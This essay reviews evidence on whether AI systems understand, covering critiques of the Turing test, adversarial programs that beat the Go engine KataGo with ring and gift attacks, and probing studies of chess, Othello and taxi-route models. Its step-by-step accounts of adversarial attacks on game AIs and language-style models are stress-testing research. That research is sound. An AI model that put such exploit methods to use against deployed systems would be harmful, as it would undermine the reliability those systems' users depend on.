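Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, concluded that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI and that pursuing it was damaging the field. French (2012), in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, wanted researchers to build computers that interact with people instead of imitating them. Harnad (1992), however, in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defended being indistinguishable from people as a scientific criterion.

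Harnad's criterion is reasonable for building a model of the human mind, because such a model should make the same mistakes we do. But requiring human mistakes makes it harder to test whether a system understands chemistry.

French had earlier argued that the test was also extremely hard. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he predicted that no computer could pass a rigorous version unless it had experienced the world as people do. The judge could ask what French called "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people build up over a lifetime. One example is whether "Brindle" would be a better name for a biscuit or a bank. People may tend to agree on the answer, but few have ever written it down.

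Jones and Bergen's results don't refute this prediction, because their judges mostly made small talk. The word-association task comes closer to testing it. Human judges, who read the associations one at a time, could hardly tell the machines' from people's. But a simple statistical program that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled examples did far better, so the machines' associations did differ from people's, as French would expect.

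Even a reliable set of subcognitive questions would mainly detect whether a speaker had lived a human life. Someone from a very different culture might also give unusual answers about biscuits and banks, but we wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand the questions.

### Proving that judges can't tell the difference

Jones and Bergen credit Hayes and Ford with identifying a statistical problem with the usual pass mark. A machine passes if the judges do no better than chance, but careless judges who guess will also do no better than chance. The tester therefore has to show that there is no difference to find, and the judges' failure to find one isn't enough.

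The ELIZA results partly address this problem. The judges spotted ELIZA in 77% of the five-minute games, so they can't all have been guessing. Guessing also can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because it would pull the rate towards 50%.

The problem remains for results near 50%. Among the students, LLaMa-3.1 with its persona won 49 of 108 games, or 45%. With so few games, the margin of error puts its true win rate between about 36% and 55%, so the students may have been able to spot the model as often as 64% of the time. The students could spot ELIZA, but that doesn't settle the question, because a judge who catches an obvious fake may still miss a good one, or catch it only slightly more often than not.

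This way of marking the test also makes it easier to pass when fewer games are played. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific workers, which counts as indistinguishable from a person because 76 games are too few to rule out a true rate of 50%. If it had won 42% of 760 games, it would clearly have failed.

A better method is to decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough games to show that the real difference is smaller. Suppose the limit is five percentage points either side of 50%. If the judges are guessing, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 1,100 independent games per system for a 90% chance of showing that the difference is within that limit. Jones and Bergen's most-tested system played 254 games in the first two experiments.

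### A version that would bear on understanding

Repeating the Turing test would measure likeness to people more precisely. To learn about understanding, the judge has to ask whether the player understands what it says instead of whether it is a machine. Turing's imaginary examiner does this when trying to find out whether a poet understands a sonnet.

An experiment could copy this. The judges would be experts in some subject and would decide only whether the speaker understood it. The machine could say that it was a machine or not mention it, since the judges would not be asked to identify it. To keep the judges from relying on style, the organisers could ask all speakers to write short, plain answers. The judges would choose their own questions and keep them secret. They would also examine the speaker on something new, such as a proof or case study written for the test, and ask what would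 change if one of its assumptions were false. Each session could last an hour, which would allow far more than four questions.

The experiment would also need speakers who lack understanding but can sound as if they have it. One group could be people who have never studied the subject but can consult a good textbook. People and machines may misunderstand in different ways, so a second group should be language models that can define the subject's main ideas but have failed separate tests of using them. ELIZA would be unsuitable because its lack of understanding is too easy to detect.

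Suppose the judges accept 90% of people who know the subject, but only 10% of the speakers in each of these two groups. A verdict that a new machine understands would then have a likelihood ratio of about 9, raising a 50% prior to 90%. If the judges instead accepted 60% of the textbook readers, they would need harder questions before testing any machine.

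## Can a superhuman record hide basic failures? The evidence from Go

Sounding human can help a machine impress the judge in a Turing test, but it doesn't help in the board game Go, where the rules decide who wins. The best Go programs have records that no person can match, yet in 2022 researchers found a way to beat one of them almost every time, with a strategy that loses to amateurs. So even a record like that may not show that a program has mastered the game.

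### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program available to the public. It combines a neural network with search. The network estimates how promising each possible move is and how likely each player is to win. KataGo uses these estimates to look ahead by trying a promising move, adding a likely reply, running the network on the new position and updating its estimate of the first move. Each position it adds is one search step.

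KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict which moves the search had favoured and who had won. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave it better moves to learn from.

According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after fairly little training. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang and colleagues studied a version of KataGo trained with about 30 times as much computing as the one that beat ELF OpenGo.

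Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one lost. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that version of KataGo's rating at about 5,120 when it searches 4,096 steps per move. The highest rating any person had reached was 3,877, and a player with that rating should win about one game in 1,300 against KataGo. The exact odds are doubtful because the estimate relies on games between programs, but KataGo was clearly far better than any person at ordinary Go.

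### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it couldn't learn from its losses, and had the adversary play against it repeatedly. A program that trains by self-play normally predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Anyone with a copy of KataGo could do the same, because this only requires running the network, not access to its internal settings. The adversary started by playing at random, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

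The first successful adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring. It secured one corner and left some stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules, KataGo got no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, although human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, but this reveals little about whether KataGo understands Go. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule against passing too early.

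They then trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one exploited a flaw in how KataGo plays. The attack has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a small group of stones in an open part of the board.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring, which Go players call a cyclic group.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere.
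4. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, although the adversary used only 600. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

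The adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Strength here is not *transitive*, just as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single rating can describe these results. If the adversary's wins over KataGo counted like any other wins, its Elo rating would be above 5,700, nearly 2,000 points higher than any human's.

A person can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap, meaning it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used the method against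 several leading programs.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's long record didn't reveal the weakness because almost none of its opponents built rings. It played most often against itself, and a program that misjudges rings as safe has no reason to attack one. Wu had noticed some years earlier that programs like his misjudged such positions, but nobody had built a program to steer games towards them.

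Wu suggests a cause in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group will survive, a player has to count its liberties. Wu thinks the network does something like start at one stone, follow the group in every direction, and add up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would keep going round and count the same liberties again.

Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the enemy group it is fighting has 12. The ring will normally run out first. But if KataGo counts round the ring three times, it gets 24, so the ring appears to be well ahead and KataGo has no reason to defend it. Wu estimates that this faulty method works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so training rarely corrects it. If he is right, the network has learned a shortcut, much like the model that learned to recognise hospitals instead of pneumonia.

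Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few components responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same components. These findings support the view that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't confirm that the network counts in the way Wu describes.

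### Training on known attacks

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness. Wu had already begun the first in December 2022, when he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained rings. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary eventually stopped winning.

The defence failed against an adversary that could adapt. Tseng and colleagues trained the original adversary further against the defended KataGo, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training used only 8% as much computing as the defence, and the new strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

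In February 2024 Wu added positions from two newer attacks. One of these, another ring attack, had been winning 65% of its games at 4,096 search steps, but it won only 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games against that version at 4,096 search steps.

They also discovered an attack that doesn't use a ring, called the *gift attack*. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the adversary's apparently dead groups then survives, and KataGo's position collapses. KataGo had the information it needed, because the network's input marks moves that the rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games when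 KataGo used 512 search steps, which is enough for superhuman play, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched further.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and the adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo had learned to resist the adversary, the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just faced.

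After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 90% of games against the final KataGo. Its win rate fell to 59% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps and to 42% at 65,536. Like every other adversary in the series, it used a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but these differences hardly matter to a person who knows how to defend against one.

The nine rounds did help somewhat. Two adversaries that hadn't taken part in them trained separately against the final KataGo. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 search steps, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Training the adversaries used 18 times as much computing as training the defences, so a more efficient way of finding new attacks might let developers train defences against many more of them.

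### A different kind of network

The weakness might instead come from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. These networks combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so they may have trouble recognising a large ring. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a vision transformer processes the whole board at once, which might help.

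Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer. It was weaker than KataGo but played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adapted ring attack still beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 search steps. The program even misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where the whole ring should be easier to recognize.

This result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots. But they tested only one fairly small transformer, and they acknowledge that a much deeper network might do better.

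The table shows how often adversaries beat each version at different search levels, as measured by Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues.

| Program attacked | Attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
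| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on known attacks, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026, KataGo lost a three-game match in Seoul to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). But he won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

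PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* that Shin had become the first human to defeat KataGo. That isn't quite right, since Pelrine and others had beaten it years before. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) more carefully calls Shin the first player to beat it in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

The handicap was large for a player of Shin's strength. It was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin began the final game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

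Shin used his advantages sensibly. 羊城晚报 reports that in the second game he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He then avoided unnecessary fights and defended his lead to the end.

Shin's result is therefore evidence about the gap between KataGo and the best human player in ordinary Go. Shin lost one of three games from positions that should be 99% safe, which suggests that the gap is still wide, though three games are too few to measure it. Pelrine's wins concern KataGo's worst case. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by playing well, while Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and win with a strategy that would be hopeless against a competent amateur.

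### Whether newer versions are still vulnerable

A month after Shin's match, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and people had then copied its strange moves and could win even after giving the machine nine handicap stones. He called this exploiting a bug rather than winning by real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

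Ke's description closely matches the ring attack. He may be right about AlphaGo too, because several programs trained in a similar way have the same weakness, but nobody can check, since AlphaGo no longer plays. He also didn't give any program versions or game records, so his remarks are weak evidence about KataGo in 2026.

The published experiments don't show whether KataGo's newer networks are still vulnerable to ring attacks either. KataGo began releasing these larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because that would have required changes to their attack software. Shin's match doesn't help, because he had no need to build a ring. The newer networks may no longer be vulnerable, but their greater strength is no reason to think they are safe. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became vulnerable to ring attacks early in training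 and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it got stronger.

### A missing concept or a rare blind spot

One interpretation is that KataGo lacks a concept that human beginners have. A beginner who learns what a liberty is can count a ring's liberties correctly, because she knows to count each empty point once. Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually just by capturing the group inside the ring.

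They propose a standard for such cases. A system is *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to predict when the system will fail. None of the defended programs met even the weakest form of this standard, because each made a losing mistake that an ordinary amateur would have avoided.

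The other interpretation is that KataGo understands Go well but has a rare blind spot. People used it for years without exploiting the flaw, and finding the attack took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary could also use the outputs of KataGo's network and play against a frozen copy as often as needed. No human player has faced such an opponent. If we could freeze a grandmaster and let a program practise against him millions of times, it might find some absurd way to beat him too. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it was trained to beat KataGo, so their wins don't show that people lack such weaknesses.

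This is a good reason not to conclude that KataGo understands nothing about Go. But the comparison with a frozen grandmaster is less convincing after the defences. A grandmaster who lost several rings would presumably work out what was happening and watch for the next one. KataGo could learn from a great many examples, and the next adversary still beat it with a slightly different ring. It seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

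Access to the network helped Wang and colleagues find the attack, but Pelrine could use the attack against programs whose networks he couldn't consult. The original adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs would normally have no chance against either program.

The gift attack is better explained as a blind spot than as a missing concept, because it depends on a rule that rarely affects a game, and searching a few moves further usually exposes the mistake. For rings, the evidence favours a missing concept, at least in the versions researchers have tested. A program can therefore understand most of Go very well and still lack one of its elementary ideas.

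Which interpretation is right matters less to someone who only wants to rely on KataGo, because a ring attack could beat the tested versions either way.

### What would decide between them

An experiment could distinguish the two interpretations by training KataGo on some kinds of ring and testing it on others. Each test would use two positions that differ by one stone, only one of which contains a complete ring. If KataGo has learned the general rule, it should judge positions with unfamiliar rings about as accurately as the matching positions without a ring. If it does well only on the kinds of ring it trained on, it has learned a list of exceptions.

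Researchers would then train several new adversaries against the improved program, starting from different strategies and using at least as much computing power as the successful attacks did. If these adversaries could no longer win with rings, even when KataGo searched very little, that would suggest the original failure came from a lack of the right training examples. If they kept finding new rings that worked, that would greatly strengthen the case that KataGo lacks a concept. The larger networks released since May 2024 would be the best ones to test first.

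## Have models trained by imitation learned the rules behind their examples?

It is hard to say exactly what KataGo is missing, because nobody can write down everything a strong Go player understands. Legal moves are easier to study, because a program can check whether a move obeys the rules. Several research groups have therefore trained small models only on lists of legal moves or valid directions, then tested whether the models had learned the rules behind the lists.

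Models trained by imitation learn to reproduce examples. Large language models start out this way, with text that people have written. If a small model can learn the rules of a game from examples alone, then models can learn more by imitation than the "stochastic parrots" criticism implies.

### Taxi routes and the map they imply

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The models never saw a map. The real street network, with 4,580 intersections, determined which turns were possible.

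One model was trained on shortest routes, another on slightly varied shortest routes and a third on random walks. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96–99% of their routes could be driven. The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding an imaginary street only when a route couldn't follow real ones. The result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

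Detours also led to invalid routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much less affected, and still produced a valid route 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". But the routes alone can't show whether a model has a bad map or is tracking its position wrongly on a good one. A driver with a perfect map will also give impossible directions if he thinks he is one street further north than he is.

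### Why high next-step accuracy can mislead

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect 4 in which each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up until near the end.

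A model has fully recovered the rules if, after any legal sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model meets this standard if it always allows exactly the legal next steps. Getting the next steps right nearly every time is much weaker evidence, because two positions can allow the same next steps and differ only in what they allow many steps later.

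They therefore used two tests that looked further ahead. The first checked whether the model allowed the same onward routes after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The second checked whether it allowed different onward routes after two routes that led to different places. The random-walk model was almost perfect on the second test but scored 0.50 out of 1 on the first. The other two models scored 0.10 or less on the first test, although nearly all of their individual turns were legal.

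### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used an adversary to look for mistakes in chess. They call a model *sound* if it never continues a legal, unfinished game with an illegal move. In symbols, if W(s) is the set of legal moves after a sequence s, and m(s) is the move the model chooses, then

m(s) is in W(s) for every legal sequence s where W(s) isn't empty.

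A sound model produces only legal games, but it may play terribly and never make some legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose this modest standard because, in theory, a model can learn to meet it from examples alone, but can't learn the exact set of legal games that way.

A single illegal reply proves that a model is unsound, but there are far too many chess games to check them all. The adversary therefore tries to provoke an illegal reply, playing only legal moves as White while the model plays Black. On each turn, the strongest adversary considers every legal move and finds the probability that the model would give to its most likely illegal reply. It then plays the move that makes this probability highest.

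Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games, with 500,000 in the first, two million in the second and ten million in the third. The others contained 500,000 high-quality human games, eight million games played by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. They trained some models to predict the next move in each game and others to give equal probability to every legal move. They also trained half of the models to report the position of the pieces.

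The table shows the results for the model that learned to predict the next move in ten million random games. Each adversary played 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings in the training set.

| How White chose among its legal moves | Games in which the model broke the rules |
|---|---|
| The move the model found most likely | 17% |
| The move the model found least likely | 52% |
| A random move | 67% |
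| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97% |

On ordinary test games, 99.86% of this model's moves were legal. A random game in the training set lasted 97 moves on average. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy that supplied every move would break the rules in about 13% of games. The adversary raised the figure to 97% by finding positions where errors were much more likely.

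About half of the 97% comes from the model declaring an unfinished game over, which counts here as breaking the rules. Counting only illegal moves, the rate still rose from 6% when White played the moves the model rated most likely to 44.5% under attack.

None of the 24 models was sound, though some looked much safer than others. The strongest adversary succeeded in just under 40% of games against the model that learned next-move prediction from Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model did well because its moves kept bringing games back to familiar positions. When they started games with random legal moves instead of familiar openings, the adversary's success rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. The model had seemed to follow the rules better partly because the original test began in positions like those it had trained on.

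Game length explains some of the other failures. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many models, especially those trained to predict every legal choice, suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. Length doesn't explain the 97% result, because those games lasted only about 52 moves on average after the opening. The network's design doesn't explain it either, because Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models with a different design, and the matching model broke the rules in 98% of games under attack.

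Like KataGo, these models did well on ordinary games but very badly in the worst case. But an illegal move doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the rules. The models received only written moves such as "e2e4", so they were in effect playing blindfold. A person who knows the rules may also make illegal moves without a board, because she forgets where the pieces are. Balogh and Jelasity didn't compare the models with human players.

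The kind of mistake a model makes gives some evidence of its cause. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square has probably lost track of the board. The strongest adversary more often provoked other errors, such as moving a piece that couldn't legally move. The model could make those errors because it has lost track of the board or because it has learned a wrong rule, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which.

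### Reading a board from a model's internal activity

As a model processes a list of moves, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether these contain information about a particular square, researchers collect activations from many games and label each example with what was on the square. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which calculates

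score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A positive score might mean that the square is occupied. The researchers then check the probe on games it didn't train on.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many discs, so a disc is often no longer the colour it was when it was placed.

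"Emergent World Representations" (Li et al., 2023) describes a small language model trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The model was given only the names of the squares where players moved, but just 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal. The researchers then trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. On test games, including those with the fourth opening, only 0.02% of its moves were illegal, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

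Their best probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they used the same method on an untrained network. Linear probes misread more than 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a linear probe to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. It got 99.6% of squares right.

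### Why a readable board may not be in use

A probe shows that information about the board is present in the model, but the model may not use it. Doctors can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, though the hand doesn't use that information. A powerful probe could also be working out part of the board position on its own, because the moves determine where every disc is. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps to rule out that possibility, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information to choose its moves.

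Researchers can test that by changing the activations. Li and colleagues altered them until the probe read a different colour on one square, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the direction their linear probe had found.

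In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell an analogy for this experiment. A crow hears two people calling out Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves of its own. You find seeds near its perch, laid out like the current board. You rearrange a few seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. You would then have good reason to think the crow was using the seeds to choose its moves.

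The Othello model doesn't seem to rely only on its internal representation of the board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the model may be able to find legal moves by a simpler method. But changing the represented board still changed the model's moves, so it probably used more than one method at once.

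The model trained on random games also did well on two behavioural tests by Vafa and colleagues, and it played almost perfectly when they forced it to make unexpected moves. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as they introduced such moves. The first model probably learned the rules better because random games contain many legal moves that no good player would make.

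### The evidence from chess probes

Balogh and Jelasity could also read much of the board from their chess models with probes, but they concluded that in most of the models this board had no causal role in choosing moves. For the next-move model trained on ten million random games, the probe read 96% of squares correctly, or 88% when they left out squares that it correctly read as empty.

One adversary played the moves that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This should have been an effective attack if the model had relied on that reading, but it provoked an illegal move in only 54% of games, less often than random moves did. Only 14% of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

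Extra training on the position of the pieces didn't help much either. It made the probe almost perfect, but the strongest adversary still beat the corresponding model in 98% of games. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the changes to the last layer that would most improve the probe's reading with those that would most improve the predicted move. The two sets of changes were almost unrelated in every model.

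This is good evidence that the models didn't choose their moves using the board representation that these probes found, but weaker evidence that they had no useful one anywhere. The probes examined only the last layer, where a model has almost finished choosing its move. A representation used in the middle layers might leave only a trace in the last one. In a layer with 768 numbers, we should also expect most pairs of directions to be almost unrelated. Finally, the probes classified pieces as black or white, although Nanda and colleagues had found that classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's worked better in Othello.

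A more direct test would repeat the Othello experiment in the middle layers of the chess models. When an adversary provoked an illegal reply, the researchers would correct the model's internal board and run the same layer again. If the reply became legal, the model had probably lost track of the pieces. If it stayed illegal, the model had more likely misapplied the rules.

### A good map with an unreliable position

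Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map of Manhattan inside Vafa and colleagues' random-walk taxi model. For 99.6% of the intersections they checked, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the model's activations that the taxi was there.

The researchers then took cases where the taxi was one turn from its destination and changed the position recorded in the model's activations to another intersection that needed a different final turn. The model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and it did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used random intersections instead. The model was therefore using the recorded position to choose turns.

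The map included streets as well as intersections. When the researchers activated an intersection and gave the model a turn to make, the correct next intersection had the strongest response for 77% of streets and one of the five strongest for 93%.

The model went wrong mainly because it failed to track the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the current intersection is usually strong enough that the overlap doesn't matter. When that signal weakens, the model may respond to the wrong intersection and choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is.

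The signal weakened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and had at least 20 left. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already chosen different test routes so that poor long-distance planning wouldn't look like a poor map.

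Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the test in which two routes lead to the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, the model's activations gave the correct intersection after both routes, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures came from difficult positions later in the ride, so the test had measured more than whether the model recognised that both routes led to the same place.

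When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With frequent detours, the share of rides that reached their destination rose from 63% to 72%. The remaining 28% failed, so either the model had problems besides losing track of its position, or strengthening the signal only partly fixed that problem.

Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer that the random-walk model's map was incoherent, though they were right that it gave unreliable directions. For the model trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence supports their conclusion that it had learned a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of its intersections with the same accuracy, and it failed every ride in their detour test.

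### How far this carries to large language models

The chess and taxi models each learned one narrow task, while large language models train on many kinds of text. Developers also train today's leading models with rewards for good answers, so these models no longer learn by imitation alone. We therefore can't use the failure rates of small models to estimate how often a large one will fail.

Some findings extend beyond the original small models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. The Othello result therefore doesn't depend on one network design, though it doesn't show how well a chatbot tracks a situation that someone describes in conversation.

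Vafa and colleagues tested this more directly with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted different further clues for each set, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. This is evidence that a model can give correct answers while reasoning inconsistently, but GPT-4 is an old model, so the result doesn't measure current models.

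Looking inside models also gives evidence that they can learn general rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small model trained on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round to zero at 113, much as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. At first the model memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it got nearly all the new ones right.

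Researchers found that the model had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. For each possible answer c to a + b, it calculated roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) over five values of k.

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1 alone, the answers on either side would score about 0.998, so the correct one would barely stand out. Terms with larger values of k widen the gap. This is a general method for addition on a circle, and the model learned it from examples alone.

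The evidence from large models is more mixed. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers made the pattern much stronger, the model turned unrelated conversations to the bridge and claimed to be the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, as the edited board affects the Othello model's moves.

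Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining several methods. One estimates the total and others work out its last digit, which together give 95. In experiments on logic, however, a poor method sometimes outweighed a good one. Researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when it contained an absurd premise, such as "all vegetations are institutions".

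Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad behavioural success can't show whether a model uses a unifying rule or many shallow methods. They are right about tests on which both give the same answers, as with Clever Hans's sums. But the conclusion is too strong if it covers every possible test, since absurd premises exposed the poor method in the logic experiments.

The evidence from inside models also has gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that knowledge of how models work has fallen behind what they can do. Finding one mechanism inside a large model doesn't show that that mechanism controls the model's answers to other questions. The examples from Claude also come from versions far less capable than newer ones.

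### What agreement between the two kinds of evidence would settle

Two results together would be very strong evidence that a chess model had learned the rules of chess and used them to choose its moves. The first is that it keeps making legal moves against several strong adversaries, even in strange positions and very long games. The second is that when researchers change a piece on its internal board, its moves change as the rules require. Memorised games wouldn't explain its success in unfamiliar positions, and the change in its moves would show that it uses the internal board to choose them.

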